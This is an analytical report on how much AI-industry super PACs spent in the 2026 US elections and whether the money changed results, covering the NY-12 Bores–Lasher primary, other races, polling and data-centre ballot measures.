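Double counting may explain the gap, because a purchase can appear again when a committee amends a report. For June, Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* (2026) lists six digital advertising purchases by the committee of exactly $294,142 within three days, and five of exactly $114,285 in one day. Excluding the first appearance of each, repeated amounts of $50,000 or more between 12 and 18 June total about $2.5 million, more than enough to cover the difference. However, committees also buy in equal instalments, and Jobs and Democracy's total outlay of $20.07 million by the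 end of September is consistent with either figure. The lower figure is more likely because separate counts match it.

Rogelberg's total seems likely to rest on Transformer's higher count, because she cites Transformer elsewhere. If it does, the pro-Bores side spent between $17 million and $19 million in total, about $3.7 million of it from committees other than Jobs and Democracy and Guardrails Alliance. That is close to the $3.5 million that Lasher attributed to the crypto billionaire, whom Moore (2026) identifies as Chris Larsen in *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*.

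With Bloomberg's money included, outside spending in the race looks more even than headlines about a "proxy war" suggest. His $10 million for Lasher and Think Big's $8.16 million against Bores total about $18 million, close to what outside groups spent for Bores. City & State (2026) said super PAC money made the race the city's most expensive primary that year. Outside groups spent roughly $330 to $345 per vote cast.

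By 10 June, Think Big and the pro-Bores committees had each spent about $6.5 million. In the remaining two weeks, Think Big spent around $1.6 million more, while Jobs and Democracy spent at least $9 million more, some of it on newspaper advertisements, digital billboards and a billboard truck. New York opens early voting ten days before a primary, so some people had already voted by the time they saw these advertisements.

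### The polls

Most of the published polls came from firms that work for Democrats, and some of those firms may have been working for people with a stake in the race. Emerson College, which ran the last poll, is independent.

| Date | Event or poll | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Bores enters the race | | | | |
| November 2025 | Leading the Future begins its campaign against him | | | | |
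| December 2025 | Think Big's first advertisement | | | | |
| January 2026 | Think Big's Palantir advertisement | | | | |
| 4–9 February | Schoen Cooperman | 9% | 8% | 23% | 16% |
| 9 February | Nadler endorses Lasher | | | | |
| 22–25 February | Schoen Cooperman | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| 26–27 February | Public Policy Polling | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| 25 February – 2 March | GQR | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% |
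| 9–13 March | Hart Research | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% |
| 16–22 April | Honan Strategy Group | 19% | 28% | 20% | 9% |
| 6–9 May | Hart Research | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% |
| 11–15 May | Tavern Research | 20% | 16% | 17% | 9% |
| 12–14 May | GQR | 26% | 23% | 14% | 17% |
| 16–17 May | Emerson College | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% |
| 4 June | First televised debate | | | | |
| 23 June | Result | 34.9% | 38.9% | 10.9% | 6.1% |

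Polls taken within days of each other differed by more than any advertisement was likely to move voters. In late February, one firm had Lasher at 6 per cent and another had him at 19, so it is safer to compare polls by the same firm. In GQR's polls, Bores rose 15 points and Lasher rose 12 between early March and mid-May. In Hart Research's polls, Bores rose 2 points and Lasher rose 6 between March and May. Schlossberg fell in both.

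The polls suggest that Bores and Lasher rose together as Democrats learned who the two assembly members were. No AI committee attacked Lasher, which makes it harder to credit Bores's rise to the attacks on him.

A bigger limitation is that the last published poll ended on 17 May, before most of the money was spent, so no published poll could have shown the effect of the late advertising. After 4 June, Think Big spent about half its total and Jobs and Democracy spent more than three-quarters. In mid-May, nearly a third of Emerson's respondents were still undecided. Lasher finished 17 points above his share in that poll and Bores 15 points above his, so the late deciders seem to have split almost evenly between them.

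### The result

Lasher won with 41,940 votes to 37,637 for Bores, out of 107,890 votes in total. Schlossberg had 11,719, the scientist Nina Schwalbe 7,819 and Conway 6,588. Early returns were close, but Lasher pulled away and the Associated Press called the race shortly after 10 p.m., according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*.

The margin was 4,303 votes, or 4.0 per cent of the votes cast. The number of voters the attacks would have had to sway to decide the race depends on whether those voters switched to the winner, chose another candidate or did not vote.

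- If the advertisements turned Bores supporters into Lasher supporters, each one counted twice, because Bores lost a vote and Lasher gained one. It would have taken 2,152 people, or 2.0 per cent of voters. That is about one in twenty of those who voted for Lasher.
- If they sent Bores supporters to Schlossberg or another candidate, or persuaded them to stay at home, each one counted once. It would have taken 4,304 people, or about 4 per cent of the electorate.

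These are net figures, so if the advertisements also won Bores some votes from people who resented them, they would have had to drive away that many more voters. Still, an effect of two voters in a hundred is too small to rule out, and the polls, whose margins of error were 4 to 6 points, could not have detected it.

### Why he lost

The simplest explanation for Bores's narrow loss is that Think Big's attacks caused it. The group spent $8.16 million telling Democratic voters that he had profited from deportations. NOTUS counted the result as one of the network's first wins in a competitive race.

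The geography partly fits this explanation. Lasher won many precincts on the Upper East Side, where Bores was a sitting assemblyman and should have been strongest. Bores did best in younger areas such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards. Older voters watch more television, so they probably saw more of the attack ads. But they are also the most likely to value an endorsement from Nadler or Bloomberg, and the precinct results can't separate the effect of the ads from that of the endorsements.

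Others think the attacks made Bores a contender. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Izaguirre also thought the spending seemed to lift Bores's campaign, but Moore wrote that it was unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt Bores.

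Calvin's claim about the polls is difficult to check because none of the published polls predates the attacks. The only one with Bores in single digits, at 9 per cent, was taken in early February, about two months after Think Big's first advertisement. If that poll was accurate, two months of attacks had not yet made him a contender. Bores clearly gained national press coverage and donors from outside the district, which an ordinary assemblyman could not have expected. But Lasher rose in the polls over the same period, which suggests that this attention won Bores fewer votes than Calvin implies.

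Calvin also took the fact that Leading the Future did not celebrate as a sign that it knew it was not responsible. Asked about the result, Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". A more ordinary explanation for the reticence is that the new nominee had co-sponsored the same law, and boasting would have annoyed him.

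A third explanation is that Public First's money cancelled out Think Big's. If the two kinds of advertising were equally effective per dollar, Bores should have gained ground in the last two weeks, when Jobs and Democracy outspent Think Big by about six to one. Instead, he trailed by 2 points in Emerson's May poll and lost by 4. He might have lost by more without the late money, but the result suggests that very large sums moved few voters at that stage, which is a reason to doubt that Think Big's smaller sum moved many.

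However, the comparison is imperfect. Think Big had been attacking Bores since December, when few voters had an opinion of him, and early attacks may have more effect than a late defence. Public First's help also gave Lasher and Schlossberg their best line at the debate, so the network may have spent part of its $13 million repairing damage that its own involvement had caused.

The simplest explanation is that Lasher was the stronger candidate for reasons unrelated to AI. Nadler, the retiring congressman, endorsed him, as did the governor and a former mayor. Lasher also had a base on the Upper West Side, as Nadler did when he beat Carolyn Maloney, the Upper East Side's congresswoman, after redistricting put them in the same primary in 2022. Maloney and several large unions, including the city's teachers' union, endorsed Bores, but Nadler's endorsement was the most natural guide for voters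 who had liked him. Rogelberg reports that people had expected Lasher to win.

Endorsements may have won Lasher the race, but one endorser, Bloomberg, also spent $10 million, which paid for a great deal of advertising. Bloomberg is one of the richest men in the city, and nothing suggests that he spent the money because of AI.

Whichever explanation is right, Bores did not lose because his side was outspent, since the outside money for him roughly matched the money against him and for Lasher combined. Both candidates also wanted AI rules. Rogelberg reports that after beating Bores, Lasher pledged to pursue the same AI agenda, so a Manhattan Democrat who cared a great deal about AI could comfortably vote for either. Leading the Future kept Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, out of Congress, but Lasher was one of the bill's co-sponsors.

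Public First also did not get the result it wanted. Kovacevich said the network had wanted to be able to say it had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion". It would have gained less from a win than one might expect from the amount spent, because the seat was likely to go to a supporter of AI rules anyway.

### What evidence would settle it

The best evidence of the attacks' effect would come from an experiment. Think Big sent some of them by post and over streaming services, which can both target particular addresses. If it had left out a random set of precincts, anyone could compare Bores's vote share there with his share in the rest. Television advertisements reach the whole district, so they leave no comparison group. Committees sometimes withhold advertising from random households or areas to measure its effect, but neither network has published such a test.

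A survey that interviewed the same voters in the spring and again after the primary could provide some of the same evidence, but it would have to be large. Detecting a 2-point difference between people who had seen the attacks and people who had not would take roughly 9,000 respondents in each group, and the biggest published poll of the race had 910. Interviewing the same people twice would reduce the number needed, though probably not to the size of an ordinary poll. The survey would still be weaker evidence than an experiment, because voters who notice political advertisements differ from those who don't.

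About 18,000 more people voted than in the 2022 primary, which is four times Lasher's margin. The state's voter file, which records who voted in each election and their age and address, but not whom they voted for, would help explain the increase. If it came from the younger neighbourhoods where Bores did well, that would support the idea that the fight over AI brought him new voters. If it came mostly from older West Side Democrats, Nadler's endorsement and Bloomberg's advertising would be better explanations. Either result would only be suggestive, because the two primaries were held in different months with different candidates.

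To test whether the attacks made Bores a contender, researchers would need a poll from October or November 2025, before the attacks began. Campaigns often commission one when a candidate enters a race, and Leading the Future may well have polled the district before choosing him as a target. Somebody probably still has the results. Exit interviews could have asked voters when they had decided and whether they had heard about Palantir, Anthropic or Nadler's endorsement. That would have been the cheapest way to learn which of these mattered, but it was only possible until primary night.

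## Whether the money changed who won elsewhere

Outside New York's 12th district, usually only one of the two networks advertised in a given race, and it most often supported a candidate who was already ahead. This makes it hard to show that the money caused a win, even though a network can easily claim credit for one.

### What each total counts

AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a figure Stan cites from Molly White's tracker. Between $25 million and $27 million of that went to the fight over Alex Bores. Spending on the other 67 seats averaged about $800,000.

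The published totals cover different things. The two networks' own totals add up to at least $117 million, far more than the tracker's figure for all AI committees combined.

| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $44 million on 40 candidates | Both networks' spending on House and Senate candidates to the end of June | CNBC |
| $59.2 million | Both networks' direct spending on congressional races to late October | The Intercept |
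| $79 million across 68 seats | All AI-focused super PACs in House and Senate races | Stan |
| At least $54 million | Everything Leading the Future spent, including money that bought no advertising in a federal race | NDTV Profit |
| More than $63 million | Everything Public First says it spent, probably including its non-profit's issue advertising | NDTV Profit |
| $250 million | Crypto and AI committees combined | White |

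By the end of the campaign, the two networks had spent roughly $62 million directly on federal races. Smaller committees probably account for most of the remaining $17 million in the tracker's total. They include Building the Future, which helped Senator Darline Graham, and the other groups that supported Bores. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent about $2 million on Republican Senate candidates.

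White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side crypto and AI committees backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Most of the $250 million came from the crypto industry, which put $64 million into Ohio's Senate race alone. The result fairly reflects how crypto did in the general election, but it is weaker evidence about AI committees, which mostly stayed out of such races.

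It is also unclear how much advertising the AI money bought, which makes its effect on votes hard to estimate. Leading the Future's two arms paid most of their expenses through two newly created Delaware companies, $17.4 million through one and $21.3 million through the other, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. The companies handled consulting and production as well as buying airtime. The Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC in May that this arrangement hid the real suppliers. In Texas, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* reported $750,000 of advertising by the network for Chris Gober, while AdImpact, cited by The Texas Tribune (2026), found that about $372,000 was spent on airing the network's advertisement for him. Digital advertising and mail may explain the difference.

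### From primaries to safe seats

The Intercept counted $50.7 million in primary spending by Leading the Future and Public First, and another $8.5 million in the general election up to late October. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million of the primary total, which leaves about $23.3 million for Public First, the same as the total in White's tracker. Excluding the Bores race, Leading the Future spent about $19 million on primaries and Public First about $10 million.

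In the autumn, Leading the Future spent $7.4 million of the $8.5 million. It reported having $34 million at the time, so it did not hold back for lack of money. Public First spent nothing on the general election until a few days before 26 October.

Sledge's figure of 5 per cent for the share spent on contested general elections can be roughly reconstructed. By the ratings he used, 31 per cent of Leading the Future's $7.4 million, or $2.3 million, had gone to competitive races, all of it for Graham in South Carolina. Public First spent about $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado. Together that is $2.9 million out of $59.2 million. The figure predates the last week of the campaign, when more money arrived for Graham. Including everything spent by the two committees supporting Graham raises the share to about 8 per cent.

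### Success rates and what they leave out

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 had won at the time of a Bloomberg count carried by NDTV Profit. Two races were still uncalled, including the Senate race in Mississippi, so the final total will be 41 to 43 wins, or 85 to 90 per cent. Public First won ten of 17, or 59 per cent. Leading the Future's success rate excludes its most expensive victory, the defeat of Bores, because it covers only candidates the group backed.

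A committee's success rate doesn't show whether its money changed who won, because the committee can raise the rate by backing candidates who would have won without the money. Fairshake claimed 86 wins in 93 races. When White sorted Fairshake's races by how competitive they were, its candidates had won all 74 in which they were clear or likely favourites and ten of the 18 close ones.

A low success rate can mislead too. Committees often send the most money to candidates in trouble, as Leading the Future did with Graham. Such candidates tend to lose even if the money helps them.

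Race ratings allow a rough estimate of how many of the 48 would have won without help. Independent forecasters rate races as solid, likely, lean or toss-up, and those ratings can be tested against White's figures for crypto committees in the same election. Favourites in solid or likely seats won 74 of the 78 general elections she counts, or 95 per cent. Crypto committees backed those candidates, but seldom with enough money to matter in such safe seats.

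Press accounts treated at least five of Leading the Future's 48 candidates as facing competitive general elections: Graham, Aaron Flint in Montana, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, Cindy Hyde-Smith in Mississippi and the Florida Democrat Jared Moskowitz. If each of those five had an even chance, and each of the other 43, as favourites in solid or likely seats, had a 95 per cent chance, then two or three of the five and about 41 of the 43 would have been expected to win without the network's help. That makes about 43 expected wins, compared with between 41 and 43 actual wins.

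That calculation assumes every candidate would win the nomination. Sitting members of Congress nearly always do, but a newcomer in an open primary may lose, and a forecaster's rating of the seat doesn't predict whom the party will nominate. Suppose ten of the 43 were newcomers with serious opponents.

| Chance that each newcomer would have won the nomination without help | Expected wins out of 48 | Wins left to explain |
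|---|---|---|
| Certain | 43 | None |
| One in two | 39 | 2 to 4 |
| One in three | 37 | 4 to 6 |

Luck alone could move the total by about two in either direction. Under the table's most generous assumption, the money might explain half a dozen seats, though Trump's endorsement or a well-known name could account for some of them. The estimate depends almost entirely on the primaries.

### What experiments on advertising predict

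Political scientists have found that campaigns change votes most in the kind of race that AI committees preferred. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) pooled 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. In these experiments, a campaign contacts a randomly chosen group of voters, then compares how they vote, or say they will vote, with voters it did not contact. In general elections, the average effect of contact on voters' choice of candidate was zero.

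They found exceptions. Contact long before an election could move opinion, but the effect faded before people voted. Campaigns also persuaded voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find voters who might care about those positions. In primaries and ballot-measure campaigns, contact did change votes.

Most of those experiments tested post, phone calls and doorstep visits. For television, the best evidence comes from *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022), which covers races from 2000 to 2018. The paper tests whether a party's vote in a county rose when its share of the advertising there rose from one election to the next. It also compares neighbouring counties on either side of a television market border, where similar voters see different amounts of advertising because they receive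 different stations. Advertising had much larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential elections, and it worked mainly by changing voters' minds, not by getting supporters to vote. The effects were still small. In a Senate race, a candidate might need hundreds more airings than the opponent to gain a fraction of a percentage point.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) reached a similar conclusion for the 2016 presidential race. Across 59 survey experiments with about 34,000 people, seeing one advertisement moved vote choice by an average of 0.7 percentage points. A well-known exception is Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw (2011), in which Texas Governor Rick Perry's campaign randomised where and when its early television advertisements ran. A heavy week of advertising raised his support by about five points, but most of the gain disappeared within a week or so, which shows why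 timing matters.

This research implies that the $4.8 million spent on Graham should have moved few votes, because it came late in a general election that voters already had strong feelings about. Half a million dollars in a House primary with little-known candidates might shift the result by a point or two, perhaps more if nobody spends against it. Even that would change the winner only in a close race.

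### Republicans in a Democratic year

Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). They won in places that neither party had expected to be close. Any judgement of the AI committees' record in November has to allow for the Democratic wave, because the candidates they helped in contested races were mostly Republicans.

Graham won 46.5 per cent of the vote in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, and lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Published totals for the AI money behind Graham range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. The higher figure combines spending by American Mission and Building the Future. Some of the money went to her primary runoff.

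Graham's defeat was a surprise, but other Republican Senate candidates lost that night in states that Trump had won easily.

| Republican-held Senate seat | Trump's margin in 2024 | AI committees' money for the Republican | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | 18 points | Up to $4.8 million | Lost |
| Kansas | 16 points | $81,000 | Lost |
| Texas | 14 points | None in White's account | Lost |
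| Iowa | 13 points | $171,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska | 20 points | $263,000, in the primary | Won |

In Kansas, Republicans lost a seat only slightly less safe than South Carolina's with almost no AI money spent. In Nebraska they held on, but Fairshake spent $13.5 million there. Five states are too few to estimate an effect, and the table cannot show whether Graham would have lost by more without the money. But if $4.8 million had gained her several points, she should have done noticeably better than Republicans elsewhere. Elon Musk's spending also suggests that money had a limited effect. Miller and colleagues report that he spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

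The candidates' party also seems to have mattered more than their position on AI. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. If voters had mainly been punishing candidates for wanting light regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. Public First spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he then lost to Shomari Figures, a Democrat, in a district redrawn to favour Republicans.

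The wave also made Public First's record look better. The group spent $600,000 against Evans in Colorado's 8th district, and he lost to Manny Rutinel, who had worked on AI legislation in the state. But Evans had won the seat by less than a point in 2024, so he would have been in serious trouble in 2026 regardless of who advertised against him.

Leading the Future helped Aaron Flint win the nomination in Montana's 1st district. Fox News called the seat reliably Republican in April, but Flint lost the general election in November. In North Carolina's 1st district, American Mission spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout's primary, which she won. Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her in the general election, and she also lost, to the incumbent Democrat, Don Davis.

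Guardrails Alliance can claim a win in both districts, though Davis was an incumbent in a good year for his party, and many Republicans who faced no such campaign lost in the same conditions as Flint. For Leading the Future, the two losses show a risk in buying influence early, because a nominee can still lose if the seat is less safe than it looks. In March, Axios had written that three Republican primary wins, including Buckhout's, were "all but guaranteeing three new pro-OpenAI lawmakers".

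### The primaries

The money is most likely to have mattered in close primaries. Each voter who switches between the two leading candidates changes the margin by two votes, so the money could have decided a ten-point win only if it caused at least five in every hundred voters to switch.

| Primary or runoff | Winner and main AI backer | AI money | Margin | Voters the money would have had to switch |
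|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina 4th, Democratic | Valerie Foushee, Public First | $1.6 million | About 1,000 votes | About 500 people |
| Texas 33rd, Democratic runoff | Colin Allred, Public First | $400,000 | 10 points | 5 in 100 |
| Texas 35th, Republican runoff | Carlos De La Cruz, Public First | $1.49 million | 16 points | 8 in 100 |
| Montana 1st, Republican | Aaron Flint, Leading the Future | $590,000 to $877,000 | 30 points | 15 in 100 |
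| Texas 19th, Republican runoff | Tom Sell, Leading the Future | $579,000 | 32 points | 16 in 100 |
| Texas 9th, Republican runoff | Alex Mealer, Public First | $708,000 | 38 points | 19 in 100 |

The Texas results come from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, which is unsigned. The Texas winners finished so far ahead that no effect found in persuasion research is large enough to have decided their races, except possibly Allred's. Their first-round races were closer, and money may have helped some of them reach the runoff.

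Flint's rival in Montana, Al Olszewski, told the Los Angeles Times (*"I got crushed"*, 2026) that there was "no way as a grassroots person" he could compete. But Flint also had Trump's endorsement.

AI money is more likely to have changed the result in Foushee's race than in any other this cycle. Foushee, the incumbent, had beaten the same opponent, Nida Allam, by about nine points in 2022. This time she ended election night a little more than 1,000 votes ahead, close enough for a recount. Miller and colleagues wrote that she "sailed to primary victory", which is hard to reconcile with that margin. Public First spent $1.6 million, and that would have decided the race if it won over only about 500 people who would otherwise have voted for Allam, an effect well within the range that researchers find in primaries. The spending may also have put off some voters, since Allam was running to Foushee's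 left. But it probably helped, and Foushee might well have lost without it. If so, Public First secured the re-election of a Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI, which is close to what its founders had in mind.

Leading the Future had no comparable case in the early primaries. In Texas's 8th district it spent $500,000 on Jessica Steinmann, whom Trump had endorsed. The money is more likely to have mattered in Gober's primary in the 10th district, because the seat was open and the network spent heavily, but he also had a national profile as a former lawyer for Musk's super PAC.

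In Illinois, AI, crypto and other committees advertised in the same Democratic primaries in March, and the AI and crypto industries spent almost $20 million late in the races, according to Fortune (2026). Both AI networks opposed progressive candidates there, although they disagree about regulation. Think Big spent $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman who pleaded guilty in 2013 to misusing campaign funds and who lost, and more than $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, who won. Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* credits her victory partly to help from crypto and pro-Israel groups as well, so nobody can tell which of the three sets of donors made a difference.

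That problem extends beyond Illinois. Duong, who works for a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, points out that the crypto and AI networks spent in a few of the same races.

Attack campaigns in Democratic primaries offer a more useful comparison for the Bores race. White lists three that crypto committees ran during 2026: $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton for the Senate in Illinois, $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford for a House seat there, and $2.1 million against Oliver Gilbert in Florida. All three candidates won their primaries and then their seats. Of the four, only Bores lost. The committees may have chosen strong opponents, and the candidates who won may still have lost some votes to the attacks. Still, one success in four is poor evidence that a few million dollars of attacks can reliably defeat a candidate.

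By the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries, according to CNBC. Around the same time, after 35 elections, Fortune judged that AI companies were getting "very little in return". Both can be right if most of the 25 would have won without the group's money.

### State races

The FEC collects reports on federal elections only, so the national totals don't include races for governor or state legislature. A full count requires adding reports from fifty state agencies, which have different deadlines and rules.

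The evidence is patchy. A super PAC backed by Meta spent more than $1.2 million on state-level primaries in Texas, including legislative races, according to The Texas Tribune. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida. He had Trump's endorsement, so the money probably did not decide his race.

Spending may matter more in state legislative races because the electorates are small. A Texas House district has about 195,000 residents, roughly a quarter of a congressional district's population, and far fewer people vote in its primaries. Many candidates have modest budgets and little press coverage, so $100,000 from a committee can pay for most of what voters hear.

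The best evidence on outside spending also comes from state legislatures, because *Citizens United* created something close to a natural experiment. Before the 2010 ruling, about half the states banned or restricted independent spending by corporations, and the ruling removed those limits. *The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016) compared those states with the ones that had never had such limits and found that the ruling raised a Republican's chance of winning a state house race by about four percentage points. *After Citizens United* (Abdul-Razzak, Prato and Wolton, 2020) made the same comparison and also found gains for Republicans.

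Those studies measure the effect of all the outside money the ruling allowed over several elections, not one industry's spending in one year. Some of the effect may come from Republicans being more willing to run once they could expect support. Even so, a four-point advantage in the chance of winning, spread over hundreds of districts, would change who won a number of seats. If AI companies changed who won in 2026 without anybody noticing, it was most likely in state legislative races.

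### A comparison that would isolate the effect

South Carolina offers the best test for the general election, because some of its counties get their television from markets centred in other states. York County gets its stations from Charlotte, North Carolina, while neighbouring Cherokee County gets them from Greenville and Spartanburg. A committee spending on a South Carolina race has good reason to buy less time in Charlotte, where most viewers cannot vote for Graham. If American Mission did so, voters in the two counties saw different amounts of its advertising.

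A researcher could then apply the border design that Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw used. The Republican candidate for governor was on the same ballot, so the researcher could subtract that candidate's vote share from Graham's in each county and compare the differences. The national wave would affect both candidates and largely cancel out. If Graham did better relative to the other Republican where her side's advertising was heavier, that would be reasonable evidence that the money worked. AdImpact sells data on which ads ran where.

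Primaries need a different design because a candidate's result cannot be compared with that of a same-party candidate on the same ballot line to control for other influences on the vote. The networks would have to run the precinct experiment that Think Big could have run in New York, withholding advertisements from one precinct in ten in every primary they entered. A congressional district has around 400 precincts, so 25 primaries would provide about 10,000, enough to detect a difference of about one point between precincts that received the advertisements and those that did not. The effect in a single race, even one as expensive as Bores's, could not be measured as precisely.

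The committee would lose only a tenth of its post and streaming reach by running the experiment, but publishing the result would be harder. A committee benefits greatly when legislators believe its money decides elections, so it would have a strong reason to withhold a finding that the effect was half a point.

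## Whether voters acted on their concern about AI

The super PAC networks' advertising probably changed few election results, but voters could still have acted on their own views of AI. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57 per cent of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42 per cent said it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

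Concern about AI does not always affect a vote. *The American Voter* (1960), a study of presidential elections in the 1950s by Campbell, Converse, Miller and Stokes, gives three conditions for an issue to influence a voter. The voter must have a view on the issue, care about it enough that it can outweigh other things, and think one party is closer to that view than the other. Americans easily met the first condition on AI in 2026, but the evidence that they met the other two is much weaker.

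### Opinion and salience

Support for AI rules was broad before the campaign began. In December 2025, *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025), written for the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reported strong support for more regulation, at similar levels in both parties. The poll that Anthropic cited in February is consistent with this. But it is easy to agree that the government does too little when the question mentions no drawbacks or competing priorities.

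AI's reputation then got worse. Navigator repeated its questions in September 2026, and *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) compared the results with those from December. The share of people who viewed AI favourably fell from 49 per cent to 42, and the share who viewed it unfavourably rose from 41 per cent to 51. The share opposed to a data centre in their own community rose from 32 per cent to 58.

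The share of respondents naming AI as a priority for the president and Congress also rose, from 7 per cent to 16. Respondents could name several priorities, and more of them named the cost of living (60 per cent), jobs and the economy (44 per cent) and health care (38 per cent).

Other polls that made people choose between issues had similar results. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) ranked issues using maxdiff, a method in which people repeatedly pick the most important issue from small sets. In March 2026 AI came 30th out of 40 issues, though it was rising faster than any other. In July, Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reported hardening opposition to data centres, but its 1,100 likely voters named threats to democracy, the economy, immigration and health care as their top issues. In October only 3 per cent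 of voters in an NBC News poll called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

The result depends heavily on how many answers people can give. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* describes an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which about four in ten registered voters said new AI laws should be a high priority for Congress. That is far more than 3 per cent, but these voters could call every issue on the list a high priority, and eight in ten gave living costs that rating.

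| Poll | What voters could do | AI or data centres | Cost of living or the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator, September | Name several priorities | 16% | 60% (cost of living) |
| AP-NORC, October | Rate each item separately | About 40% | About 80% (cost of living) |
| NBC News, October | Choose one issue | 3% | First, with a plurality |
| Exit poll, November | Rate each factor separately | 56% | Nearly 90% (cost of living) |
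| Exit poll, November | Choose one issue from six | Not on the list | 39% (the economy) |

### What the exit poll measured

The figure commentators used most after the election came from an exit poll, in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, quotes this result. NBC reported that about two-thirds of voters in the same poll expected AI to do more harm than good.

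Several outlets published these findings, which made them look better confirmed than they were. According to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*, the research firm SSRS conducted the exit poll for a group of news organisations that included the major television networks and the Associated Press. NBC and CBS both report that more than half of voters called data centres a major factor, but they almost certainly rely on the same interviews.

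The 56 per cent figure is compatible with AI having changed very few votes. Voters who rate each factor separately can call any number of them major. Being asked about data centres may also lead people who had not thought about them while voting to decide that the issue mattered. Voters who had already decided to support a Democrat because of Trump or prices could truthfully name data centres as another reason. The exit poll did not ask whether people would have voted differently without the issue.

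The exit poll also made voters choose among issues. CNN's results, listed in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), were the economy on 39 per cent, democracy on 32, immigration on 14, health care on 8, foreign policy on 4 and crime on 3. These add up to 100, so AI was evidently not an option. The question therefore cannot show that AI ranked last, but the headline on Reason's article, which said voters called data centres "a top issue", has no better support.

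Accounts also differ on what voters were rating. Crowell & Moring describe it as "AI and data centers", while CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers to "AI data centers". The difference matters for judging whether voters care about rules for AI developers, though someone worried about a data center near their home could answer yes to either version.

### The data-centre measures

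Voters could act more directly where data centres were on the ballot. Published counts of these measures vary. Soon after the election, Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reported "nearly 40", Reason wrote that opponents had won all but two of 41, and Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cited a consultancy's count of 44 approved restrictions.

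By the best count, from Ballotpedia, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November and favoured limits in 40. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have helped developers or expressed support. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, which rejected a review requirement for certain large developments. After the last votes came in, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (The National Law Review, 2026) also gave the result as 40 of 41.

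Totals for the whole year are larger because they include six localities that voted before November, all for limits, and three measures due in December. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026), using Ballotpedia's scorecard, reports 50 measures in 2026, of which voters had decided 47 and favoured limits in 46.

Across all the November measures, 77 per cent of voters sided against data centres, according to Mother Jones. The campaign group Data Center Resistance claimed that technology companies and their allies had outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1. The group has reason to exaggerate that ratio, but even if it were much smaller, the industry would still have lost heavily while spending more.

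These results are a good guide to opinion in the places that voted but a poor one to national opinion. More than half of the measures came from citizens' petitions, which succeed where opponents are already organised. Ballotpedia lists 21 of the 41 in Ohio. Nine were advisory and had no legal force.

The measures also offer an unusually clear test of opinion because voters did not have to weigh data centres against other issues, such as grocery prices, or abandon their party. This is why a local referendum can produce a result of 77 per cent when a ranking question produces 3 per cent. The same person can vote to ban a data centre and, on the same ballot, for a Republican who welcomes them.

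CBS News found that most Republicans in the exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

### Candidates who ran on the issue

Several Democrats who made data centres central to their campaigns won races their party usually loses. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa called for an immediate moratorium on data centres and beat the Republican governor, Greg Abbott. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown's advertisements called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers", and Brown won by 50 per cent to 45.1. Democrats also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia on platforms that took a hard line against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

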